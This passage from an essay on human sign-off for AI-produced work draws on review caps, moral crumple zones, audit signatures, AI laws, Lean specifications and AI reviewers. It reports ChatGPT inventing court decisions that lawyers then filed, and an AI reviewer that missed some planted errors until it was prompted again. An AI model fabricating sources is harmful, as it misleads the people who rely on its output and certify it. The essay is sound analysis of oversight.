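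An institution could instead restrict how much each person may send to its reviewers. But that controls the total only if the number of people stays about the same, and a busy firm could get around it by submitting through several employees. A cap on how many slides each cytotechnologist may read, by contrast, protects the time spent on each slide however many arrive. If more arrive, the laboratory has to hire someone or let patients wait. For engineering, this suggests limiting how much each engineer may seal rather than how much each client may send.

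### Whether caps give up the benefits of AI

The strongest argument against caps is that delay also harms people. If an AI system can draft forty sound buildings a week and a cap lets only five through, families wait longer for homes and a clinic opens a year late. A cap also counts a garage the same as a hospital unless somebody weights them, and it allows a quick, experienced engineer no more than a slow one unless the limit is individual, as in cytology. A reviewer can stay under the limit and still pay no attention. A limit chosen for one generation of software will probably be wrong for the next.

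But a cap on each reviewer doesn't limit the total if the firm can add reviewers. Suppose people took 100 hours to draft each plan set before AI, or 4,000 hours for forty sets. Reviewing each set for six hours would take 240 hours in total and require eight engineers instead of one. The firm would still save most of the labour, and at $150 an hour the review would cost $900 a building. The firm would lose the extra saving from skipping the review, a saving made at the expense of the people who rely on the seal.

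Licensed engineers may be hard to find at first, since training one takes about eight years. But some who used to supervise drafting could review instead, and if a shortage raised the price of review, firms would have a reason to build tools that make it faster. A firm that can let one engineer seal forty sets has much less reason to pay for more reviewers or better tools.

A firm could fairly ask for a higher limit once its AI system makes fewer errors, but showing that it does would take careful review. A statistical rule of thumb is that if n independent checks find no errors, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. To show that errors had fallen to one in 29 sets, which would keep each building as safe, an engineer would need to check about 87 sets and find no errors. At five sets a week, that would take about four months. Showing a rate of one in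 230 would take about 690 error-free reviews, or more than two and a half years, and the vendor would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. Several firms using the same system could gather enough reviews sooner by pooling their results.

Caps therefore seem most useful where mistakes are serious and slow to appear, and where the items are similar enough to count. Slides fit that description well, but plan sets fit it only roughly. Still, a limit on plan sets high enough to allow for easy projects would rule out the worst cases. Any reasonable limit would have stopped one person from signing 400 sworn statements in a day or rejecting 121,000 medical claims in two months, without anyone having to prove what that person was thinking.

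## Whether a signature produces care or only assigns blame

Limiting how much one person may sign is worthwhile only if signing does some good in the first place. Sceptics argue that a required signature mainly settles whom to blame. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The signer can't detect most of the errors in the work.
2. The signer has no real power to refuse it.
3. When something goes wrong, people blame the signer anyway.
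4. So sign-off protects the organisation that uses the system, and not the public.

No single author makes the argument in exactly this form. Madeleine Clare Elish argues for the third premise in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), and Ben Green for the first in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). They differ on the second premise. Elish describes operators who had too little control, while Green finds that people often have the power to overrule an algorithm but use that power badly.

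Either of the first two premises alone would make the signature useless to the public, since an error gets through whether the signer misses it or sees it and can't stop it. The third explains why an organisation might want a useless signature. It doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because the person who takes the blame may also catch the error, as is supposed to happen with a professional seal.

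### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls a person a moral crumple zone if they had limited control over an automated system but take the blame for its failure, protecting the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full while the cooling water drained. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines still blamed human error.

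A later case is closer to sign-off. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software did not recognise the pedestrian, and the car's factory-fitted automatic braking was off because Uber's own system was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver had been streaming a television show, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had relied on the driver to watch a reliable machine for hours and then react in seconds, which people are known to be bad at.

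Elish also mentions a feature Tesla proposed in 2015. Before the car changed lanes by itself, the driver would have to "sign off" by operating the turn signal. The driver would have been approving a manoeuvre that the car had chosen.

Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine indicate to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The lawsuits were against the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

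This comparison suggests that people blame an operator who seems to have had a chance to prevent the harm. A signature creates that impression even when the signer had no such chance. Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents, though, so it shows that people can blame the wrong person but not how often they do. It also concerns public blame more than legal liability.

### Human oversight as a government policy

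Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency could get around that restriction by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely.

Green then compared the policies with research on how people use algorithms. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but they tend to do so to detain people whose scores favored release. Explanations and training did not reliably solve the problem, which fits the experiments with doctors.

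The policies can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. It is reasonable to expect a detective to doubt a match from such a system, but also to expect doubt from the people who chose to use it. Austria's employment service similarly praised its algorithm's precision, then answered critics by calling it a mere "second opinion" for staff to review.

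Much of this evidence concerns predictions that nobody can verify when the decision is due, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A reviewer can only compare the algorithm's prediction with their own, which is often worse. An engineer checking a beam can do better, because the calculation has a right answer once the loads are known. Even with predictions, reviewers sometimes succeed. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

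Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm in writing, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This would put the burden of proof on the organisation rather than on the employee at the end of the process. Green doesn't recommend letting the algorithm decide alone.

### Auditors who have to give their names

One reply to the sceptics is that people take more care when they expect to be blamed. Auditing provides a reasonable test. A partner in an accounting firm leads each audit, but in some countries the report used to name only the firm. When regulators began to require the partner's name or signature, researchers could compare audits from before and after the change.

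*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found improvements in the first year after Britain required the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report personally. Companies made fewer unusual accounting adjustments of the kind that can disguise poor results, and were less likely to reach an earnings target. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which state reservations about the accounts. Audit fees also rose. Comparisons with similar companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe generally still favoured the signature rule.

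The American rule was weaker. Since January 31, 2017, firms have had to name the partner on a separate form, which they may file up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a regulatory filing. The partner still signs only the firm's name on the report. Supporters expected the rule to make partners more accountable, while opponents said partners already faced strict internal controls and outside oversight, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

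Studies of the American rule disagree. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in the first year, and that audits took less time. But comparing one year with the next can't separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that changed. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) also found that several measures rose, but then compared the companies with others that the rule had not newly affected, such as those that had already disclosed their partners' names. It found no significant effect attributable to the rule on eight of nine measures of audit quality. On the ninth, companies recognised bad news in their earnings sooner.

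Li worked on both the British study and this one, so a difference in the researchers' outlook is unlikely to explain the contrast. The rules and the countries also differed. Cunningham and colleagues note that naming the partner on a separate form removes the psychological effect of personally signing the report, and that American auditors already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision. Naming partners may add little when they already have those reasons to be careful.

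The difference between naming and signing can't be the whole explanation, however. Blay, Notbohm and colleagues found no substantial change in audit quality after the Netherlands introduced personal signatures (*Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner*). But in a laboratory market, both naming and signing reduced misreporting (*The Effect of an Auditor Identity Disclosure Requirement on Audit Quality*).

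Signers can also become more careful in ways that don't help the public. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that under the American rule, auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive, but more of the warnings were false. A false warning can hasten a bankruptcy by frightening lenders, while an auditor who fails to warn about a company that collapses is in trouble. Similarly, an engineer could specify a much heavier beam than the building needs, at the client's expense, to avoid having to find out how the room will be used.

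These studies measure what a visible name adds for people who were already in charge of the audit, competent to do it and able to withhold approval. They don't measure the effect of liability as a whole, which could be much larger. A signature requirement would probably do less for someone who approves AI output without those advantages than it did for the auditors.

A better-known claim about signatures has been discredited. In 2012 Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top, before giving the information, rather than at the bottom. One of their experiments used mileage figures from car insurance customers. In 2020 the same researchers, with others, reported that they could not reproduce the effect. The following year, the research blog Data Colada presented evidence that the insurance data had been fabricated, and the journal retracted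 the 2012 paper. There is therefore no good reason to expect an engineer to review more carefully if the signature comes at the start.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies having made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In 2023 Peter LoDuca signed a filing in a passenger's lawsuit against the airline Avianca without checking that the court decisions it cited existed. His colleague Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, which had invented decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

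The case was reported around the world, but lawyers kept making the same mistake. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in filings. By the end of 2025 it listed more than 500, although many of these involved people representing themselves.

Neither of the sceptics' first two premises fits these lawyers, who could have found each invented case with a few minutes' searching and were free not to sign. They also had a professional reputation to lose. Yet some of them signed without looking. This is good evidence that liability doesn't guarantee care, even when checking is quick. It is much weaker evidence about whether liability increases care, because a lawyer who read about the Avianca fine and started checking citations does not appear in any database. Measuring that effect would require checking a random sample of filings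 over several years.

In a 2025 dispute with the insurer State Farm, a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to a second firm, which used it in a brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. A court-appointed official ordered the firms to pay about $31,000 but chose not to penalise the individual lawyers. The penalty therefore fell on the firms, which could introduce a checking procedure for everyone.

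### Laws that require the power to refuse

The other main reply to the sceptics is to give signers the competence and authority they lack. The European Union's AI Act attempts this for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

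These duties do not yet apply. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, explains that an amending regulation postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit decisions, education and the courts. For AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. Bauer also describes draft European Commission guidelines under which a high-risk system stays high-risk if the person added to the process can't in fact overturn its output.

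Bauer points out that a regulator enforcing Article 14 can see that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person would notice a bad output. Licensing boards have the same difficulty checking supervision, and Florida's board responded by questioning the engineer.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The restriction can therefore still apply to the score even if a bank employee signs off on the loan decision.

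Britain and California have since tried to define what a human must contribute. Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act says to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and lets the government add detail through regulations. Earlier guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, quoted by Green, said a decision still counts as automated if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it.

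California's privacy regulations are more specific. A human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use such systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

| | EU AI Act | Britain's 2025 Act | California's regulations | Responsible charge |
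|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Competence and training | Not specified | Must know how to interpret and use the output | A licence, and competence in the field |
| Information | Must be able to understand the system's limits | Not specified | Output and other relevant information | Enough knowledge of the project to answer for its decisions |
| Power to reject | Can override the output or stop the system | Not specified | Can change the decision | Can order changes and refuse to seal |
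| Control during the work | Can monitor and interrupt | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Who answers for a breach | The provider or the organisation using the system | The organisation | The business | The licensed professional, and sometimes the firm |

California comes closest to a good definition of review, because its requirement to consider other relevant information would at least give an engineer a reason to ask about the archive. But all three AI laws fall short of responsible charge, because none requires the reviewer to direct the work as it develops. They also place the legal duties on the organisation, whereas the sealing rules place them on a person, who can lose a licence but may have little influence over the firm's schedule. Combining the two approaches could penalise both organisations that overload their reviewers and reviewers who sign work they haven't read.

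Counting how often reviewers disagree can't replace any of these definitions. Green criticises European and British guidance for suggesting that a decision is effectively automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. Reviewers who need to show some disagreement could easily reject good output.

### When nobody could have caught the error

Giving someone authority doesn't help if they can't tell when to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats understanding and control as separate requirements for intervening, and warns about arrangements that give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm.

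Htin examines what this means for negligence, using a formula associated with the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a day's review of a plan set costs $1,200 and removes a 1-in-500 chance of a $2 million loss. The review costs less than the $4,000 expected loss it prevents, so an engineer who skips it is negligent. But if an AI system relies on patterns that no person can perceive, even unlimited checking might not reveal its mistake. The cost of preventing the loss is then effectively infinite, and the reviewer is not negligent.

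Htin worries that laws requiring oversight could produce the opposite result. A person required to catch errors that nobody can reliably catch may breach that duty simply by taking the job. Courts also judge with hindsight, when the error looks obvious. Htin would make the organisation using the AI responsible for designing a workable review. Htin would also presume that a developer was negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard. The second proposal might encourage developers to collect paperwork, a familiar weakness of New York's written evaluations.

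AI agents make individual review harder still, because they take many small steps whose combined effect becomes clear only later. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving every step defeats the purpose of using an agent. It proposes that people set rules, limits and stopping conditions before the agent starts, then inspect its records and revise the rules. For example, a research leader whose agent handles correspondence could specify which information is confidential and which messages the agent must pass on.

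In their account, whoever sets the rules must answer for the results, even if not at fault, because that person had the earlier chance to take precautions. They mean moral answerability, which involves explaining oneself to those affected and need not include punishment. This assigns responsibility more sensibly than blaming whoever clicked the last approval. It fits the engineer who writes twenty pages of instructions before an agent designs a building, but it is less useful for an error that nobody foresaw, such as the missing archive load.

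### How large a promise courts will enforce

Organisations could also show that they have competent reviewers by putting money at risk. Bauer, who runs a compliance company, models a firm that sells AI-produced work and promises to pay the client a fixed sum if the work fails. A firm with no real human oversight should find a large promise too expensive to make. Bauer examines how much of the promised sum courts will enforce, and the main danger in the model is a legal limit that is too low, not a penalty so high that it frightens reviewers.

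The client can't always prove a failure. Suppose the chance of proving it is p, where

p = θ(1 − s)

The chance that a client can prove an error is p = θ(1 − s), where θ is the chance if the checking were fully independent and s reflects how much the AI systems that produce and check the work make the same mistakes. To cover the client's loss on average, the firm must promise to pay at least 1/p times that loss. If θ is 0.85 and s is 0.4, then p is 0.51, and the firm must promise about 1.96 times the loss. If a court enforces only the actual loss, the payment can't cover the client's loss on average, because proof is never certain.

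English courts may enforce a larger sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that a court would accept the maintenance of human oversight as such an interest only in cases where the payment people expect courts to enforce is large enough to work. What people expect then affects what courts do:

next m = 1 + 3F(m)

In this equation, m is the multiple of the loss that people expect courts to enforce, and F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is large enough. The 3 is the extra amount Bauer assumes English courts would allow, based on a ruling that upheld a default interest rate four times the normal rate.

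If people expect a multiple of 2, that is large enough in about 46 percent of Bauer's cases, and the average enforced multiple is 2.38, so expectations rise and eventually settle at 4. If people expect 1.5, that is large enough in only about 1 percent of cases. The average enforced multiple falls to 1.03 and then to 1, at which point no promise can prove anything. The dividing line between these two outcomes is an expected multiple of about 1.77.

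The firm must also be able to pay. Bauer is concerned about insurers' exclusions for generative AI, which began in January 2026. In the model, if firms can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, the enforceable multiple drops to 1 and stays there even after insurance returns. If the limit lasts only one period, the multiple recovers.

The result depends on assumptions that may not hold. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human oversight as a protected interest. Bauer also based the model's numbers on legal sources and an earlier paper rather than estimating them from a large set of contracts. A firm might also avoid the rules on penalties by writing the payment as a price adjustment. In the United States, where courts tie agreed damages to the loss, the model predicts that these promises can't certify oversight at all.

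The model leaves out the individual reviewer, so a licensing board can't use it to decide how large a fine should be or to predict whether heavy fines would make engineers defensive, as the audit rule may have made some auditors. Its useful idea is that the organisation, which decides how many reviewers to hire, should have money at stake.

### Which premises survive

The first premise is true of only some errors. A lawyer can find an invented citation and an engineer can find an overloaded connection, but no one, including the judge, can check a prediction about a defendant's future. The archive falls in between, because finding it takes a call to the client. When the signer has too little time, the premise becomes true of nearly every error.

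The second premise is legally false for licensed engineers, who must refuse to seal unsafe work. The AI Act and California's regulations would also make it false on paper for many other reviewers. Whether it is false in practice depends on what happens to people who refuse. An engineer who refuses to seal thirty-five of forty plan sets is using a legal power, but may not be given the next batch.

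The third premise describes a real danger, especially for people low in an organisation, such as the safety driver and the Detroit detective. The law can counter this by making the signer's duty non-delegable, as in the Hyatt case. Licensing generally puts the blame on someone with the authority to stop the work, although an unlicensed manager who sets an impossible schedule may escape it.

A signature therefore assigns blame without producing care only where the signer can't find the errors or can't act on them. Even then, it doesn't fully protect the organisation. Jeffrey Stephan's signatures on foreclosure affidavits protected his employer only until borrowers' lawyers questioned him.

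## Conditions that would make approval of AI work checkable

Borrowers' lawyers asked Jeffrey Stephan how he approved foreclosure affidavits, and he told them. Institutions could routinely ask signers the same kind of question, or collect other evidence that someone examined the work. People have proposed several ways to do this for AI output, but few have much evidence behind them. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects. Calls for human oversight often didn't specify who would review the output, what evidence they would use, or what authority they would have to overrule it.

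### Asking signers to explain the work

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, is testing one remedy on a large scale. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field. The organisers expected such authors to struggle with basic questions about their own results. They also feared a surge in submissions. STOC had received about 800 in each of the previous two years, but submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had just risen from 20,000 to 60,000 in one year.

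STOC 2027 limits each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, let the organisers post their papers publicly, and submit a 20- to 30-minute video. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require an author to appear on screen and explain the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and they may not use the talk to fill a gap in the paper.

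A video explanation should expose an author who can't follow their own paper, but it is less likely to expose an error, because an author can sincerely explain a wrong proof. An author could also rehearse an AI-written script, since nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions. Florida's test for responsible charge is harder to prepare for because the examiner chooses the questions.

The videos also take time to watch. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, which at 25 minutes each makes almost 700 hours of video, or seven hours for each of the 99 people on the programme committee. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, even though the organisers describe the paper as the main thing they evaluate. This gives authors a good reason to prepare, but reviewers could reject a correct proof because its author speaks badly.

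The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, so the new rules did not keep the total down to the usual level. The cap limits how many papers each author can submit but not how many authors there are, though far more papers might have arrived without it. The organisers call the policies experiments. STOC will announce its decisions in February 2027, so nobody yet knows whether the videos help reviewers choose better papers.

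An engineer who recorded a 25-minute explanation of each of forty plan sets would spend nearly 17 hours just talking. Questioning the engineer about a few sets would take less time, but the engineer shouldn't know in advance which ones.

### Records that are hard to write afterwards

An AI system can now write the kind of evaluation New York requires, so a record is better evidence of human review if someone had to make it before knowing how the work would turn out.

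British Columbia requires a record of this kind. Under the bylaws quoted in Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of Structural Designs*, a structural engineer must assess a design's risks in writing after settling the concept and before starting the details. The engineer must decide how often another engineer should review the design and whether that reviewer should come from outside the firm, and record the reasons. After the review, the engineer must also record what they did about each problem the reviewer raised, including any decision to do nothing. Both engineers must keep the review record for ten years, so the design engineer could fake it only if the reviewer colluded or was very careless.

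Software can easily add to these records by logging each AI agent's request and the time of each approval. A log showing that an engineer approved 40 safety decisions in three minutes would be strong evidence of rubber stamping, but one showing three hours would be weaker evidence of care, because the engineer may have spent that time on something else. Neither log would reveal that the room was an archive unless the engineer also had to record who had confirmed the room's use.

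Good records may also help an injured person sue the engineer, which gives firms a reason to keep as few as they can. Boards don't necessarily compare the records with the work. APEGA, the engineering regulator in Alberta, reviews how firms manage their professional practice. It states in its 2025 annual report that these are not technical reviews of projects or output, so a firm with excellent procedures and poor designs might pass.

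### Checking a sample of approved work

An auditor could instead take plan sets that an engineer has already approved and examine them again. The hard part is examining enough of them. If 2 percent of approved sets contain a serious fault, the chance that n randomly chosen sets are all sound is

0.98ⁿ

An auditor who examines 149 randomly chosen sets and finds no faults can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2 percent of all sets are faulty, because at a rate of 2 percent or more the chance of finding none would be below 5 percent. If one set turns out to be faulty, the auditor needs to examine 236 to reach the same conclusion. Both figures assume that the auditor notices every fault. An auditor who misses a fifth of them would need to examine 186 sets and find no faults.

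Examining 149 sets at six hours each and $150 an hour would cost about $134,000. Spread over all the sets of a firm that produces 2,000 a year, this comes to about $67 a set, which is cheap. An engineer who seals 100 sets a year could not supply a large enough sample, so small firms would have to pool their results.

A board would struggle to do this for many firms. APEGA completed 189 practice reviews in 2021, and auditing a single firm to this standard would take nearly as many examinations. But random selection is useful even when few projects are examined, because engineers can't tell which of theirs will be chosen. British Columbia's regulator has used random selection for people, though not for plans. An older edition of Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Practice Review Guide* allowed it to choose members for review at random.

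A firm can learn faster how well its reviewers catch errors if it plants some in the plans instead of waiting for rare ones to occur naturally. If an engineer finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate for errors of that kind probably lies between 56 and 94 percent. The firm should also include some sound plans, because otherwise an engineer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. It must remove every planted error before releasing the plans, since any left in could cause the harm that review is meant to prevent.

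Planted errors test reviewers only on faults that the tester thought of. A tester might change a beam size or delete a fire door, but would probably not think of an archive that the client mentioned at a meeting. The medical experiments show that planted errors can measure how often reviewers make mistakes. They don't show that reviewers become more careful when they expect a test, though that seems likely.

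### A second engineer, chosen according to risk

Every structural design in British Columbia needs an independent review before anyone builds from it, unless it belongs to a class that the regulator exempts. The reviewer must be a suitably experienced engineer who took no part in the design. The reviewer can generally be a colleague at the same firm if the firm knows this type of structure and the design problems have well-defined solutions. An unusual structure generally needs a reviewer from outside the firm, and an engineer who works alone always needs an outside reviewer.

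Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Guide to the Standard for Documented Independent Review of High-Risk Professional Activities* (2023), which covers high-risk work other than structural design, explains that outside reviewers are used because colleagues tend to share past projects and ways of approaching a problem, and so may share a blind spot. Work that involves new and emerging technologies will usually need an outside reviewer. A regulator could reasonably treat buildings drafted by AI the same way.

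The structural reviewer examines a sample of the assumptions and details, traces how loads reach the ground, and recalculates some of the members, but doesn't repeat the whole design. If there are signs of trouble, the reviewer must look further. The firm must check the individual components separately. The review should therefore catch a badly conceived structure with far less work than designing it again, but it could easily miss one wrong load.

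A reviewer who knew what the client wanted would have a better chance of finding the archive. For other high-risk work, the regulator suggests giving the reviewer a summary of the client's requirements and the conditions of intended use. The summary takes little effort to write, and the engineer who writes it may notice a problem before the reviewer does.

British Columbia also sensibly doesn't require engineers to get a review for every repeat of a standard structural component, as long as there is a first review and further ones at intervals. For other repeated work, later reviews should at least cover anything that has changed. If an AI system produces the same kind of connection hundreds of times, an update to the system should count as a change even if the drawings look the same.

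An earlier version of the bylaws already required an independent review before construction, but this did not protect the tenants of Danbrook One, an 11-storey concrete apartment building in Langford. In Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Consent Order* (2022), the structural engineer, Brian McClure, admitted that he had failed to ensure this review. He had also relied on a colleague's design for the building's core without reviewing it. The loads on the drawings did not cover all the required conditions for balconies, corridors and exterior decks. McClure still sealed letters assuring the authorities that the design substantially complied with the building code.

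In November 2017, during construction, a principal at another firm, Skyline Engineering, looked at the drawings, and Skyline warned McClure's firm of serious concerns. McClure did not adequately address them. He later told the regulator that his firm had asked Skyline for an independent review and that Skyline had declined, which was untrue. The building lost its occupancy permit in December 2019, after the city commissioned or carried out its own review, according to Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Danbrook One*. The regulator cancelled McClure's registration and fined him $25,000.

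A third engineer then took responsibility for the repairs but fixed only the problems listed in an outside firm's report, which stated that it was not a comprehensive review. Engineers and Geoscientists BC disciplined this engineer too, for not telling the city about that limit.

Skyline's warning is good evidence that a fresh reader can find serious faults, although it is only one case. The weakness was that McClure was responsible for arranging the review of his own design, and construction went ahead without the review. Even under the current bylaws, the building authority receives the review record only if it asks. If a city required the record before issuing a permit, it would at least notice when the record was missing.

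The city still couldn't be sure the review was any good, as the peer review of the Florida bridge showed. According to Australia's model guidance on independent third party review, building surveyors may lack the expertise to judge complex structural or fire safety designs, and so may have to rely on others' competence.

### Signing the requirements instead of the result

A person could also sign a statement of what the work must achieve and have a machine check that it does. Mathematicians have already checked long and difficult proofs by writing them in Lean, a language that lets a computer do the checking. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so readers can rely on the proof without reading it.

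A proof checker cannot tell whether somebody proved the right statement. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that no beam in a building is overloaded, and writes the requirement as

capacity − load ≥ 0

If the engineer enters both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because natural numbers can't be negative. Every beam then meets the requirement, even one carrying twice its capacity. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this, and the proof would be correct, but the building could still fall down.

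An engineer who knows Lean would avoid this mistake by requiring the load to be no greater than the capacity. But the result still depends on the load entered. If someone entered 50 pounds per square foot, a machine could prove only that the archive beam is strong enough for an office.

This gives the engineer much less to read, perhaps a few pages of loads, uses and limits instead of 400 choices in a finished design. The engineer would also sign those pages before the AI system starts work, which comes closer to responsible charge than a late review does.

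The method works best where people can state exactly what they want. Mathematicians usually can, but much of a building code depends on judgement, and a client's wishes may be vague or change halfway through. Engineers can use automatic tests for some of the rest, such as by running a structural analysis under twenty combinations of wind, snow and floor loads. Unlike a proof, which covers every case its statement describes, these tests cover only the cases somebody chose. If the AI system also writes the requirements, the engineer must read them at least as closely as a design.

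### AI systems as reviewers

AI can help with the reading too. STOC lets reviewers use language models if the authors consent, and the reviewers remain responsible for their reviews and decisions under its *Call for Papers*. The previous year, STOC offered authors an optional automated review of their own papers. This is a sensible use of AI, because nobody else has to find a mistake that an author fixes before submitting.

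An AI reviewer is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system that did the work. Suppose each plan set contains 0.2 serious errors on average, and an AI reviewer finds 80 percent of them, leaving 0.04 per set. Now suppose half the errors come from assumptions that both systems share, and the reviewer misses all of those. It finds 80 percent of the other half and leaves 0.12 errors per set, three times as many. A second reviewer with the same assumptions would reduce this only to about 0.10.

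Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, tested the free version of ChatGPT as a reviewer of a student-style chemistry report. It received one sound version and five with deliberate errors, each in a separate conversation. It caught three of the five errors when Lavinda asked neutrally for an evaluation. It caught the other two after a follow-up message claimed that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong. In one of those cases, it recognised a mistake in the units but kept a false conclusion that depended on it.

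The chatbot also raised speculative concerns about the report that was sound, although it kept the correct calculation. Asking an AI reviewer to look harder may therefore produce more true warnings and more false ones, which the engineer has to tell apart. The test covered one chemistry experiment and Lavinda judged all the answers, so it can't show how often either kind of warning occurs.

Giving an AI reviewer different information from the system that did the work would probably help more than asking the reviewer to check twice. An engineer could have one AI system draft the building from the floor plan, and have another list the necessary floor loads from the notes of client meetings before it sees the design. A disagreement about the load in an archive room, for example, would then stand out. This adds almost no work, but it works only if somebody wrote down what the client said.

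### Sign-off where nobody holds a licence

Most software developers who approve AI-written code have no seal or licensing board. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) proposes a licensed profession of AI engineers. Only people with the required education and a licence could build AI systems. An independent body of engineers would write the standards and could fine members or suspend or revoke their licences. People harmed by a system could also sue an engineer for malpractice.

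Sharma's best argument is that a licensed AI engineer could refuse to skip a safety check to meet a deadline, just as a hospital can't order its doctors to commit malpractice to save money. Sharma also prefers licensing people to licensing companies, because engineers could take their licences to new firms instead of gathering in the few large companies able to get a company licence.

Critics say AI engineering has no settled standards to enforce. Sharma replies that professions usually begin with crude rules against the worst practices and improve them later. That is fair, but malpractice would depend on the profession's customary practice, which may be careless while the profession is young and moving fast. Sharma would also let the licensing body decide who counts as building AI, which could mean a few thousand people or most of the software industry.

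The proposal also fits the people who build AI systems better than those who approve the systems' output. A licensed engineer might certify that a drafting model had passed its safety tests, but could not know that someone would use it to design a floor under an archive.

The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, have a simpler rule. Anyone who contributes code to its core, the kernel, adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line and requires the person who submits the code to review everything the AI wrote. Contributors should also mark AI-assisted code with an "Assisted-by" tag, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

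This makes it clear who answers for each change, with little extra work. But by adding the line, a contributor certifies mainly that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence, not that the code works. Other developers decide separately whether to accept it. They also can't easily tell whether the contributor read the code before adding the line, and It's FOSS reports that the policy came with no commitment to enforce it.

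A company can require a senior developer to approve AI-assisted code. A senior is more likely than a junior to recognise a dangerous change, and the company's systems can block the release until the senior approves it. But the senior works for the company that wants the release, and has no professional licence to cite when refusing. The senior also becomes a bottleneck if juniors use AI to produce five times as much code. Developers can avoid the rule by not mentioning that they used AI. A rule based on what the code affects, such as payments or medical records, would be easier to enforce because it would apply regardless of who or what wrote the code.

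### The case for testing instead of reading

Some developers would rather stop reading AI-written code altogether. People read slowly, get tired and miss serious faults, while a computer can run thousands of tests after every change. A company can release new software to 1 percent of its users, watch for failures and restore the old version within minutes. These developers think their time would be better spent writing better tests than reading code.

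This is probably right for a lot of software. If a change makes a shopping site display the wrong font, the company will find out quickly and can reverse it. Reading every line would cost more than the occasional mistake.

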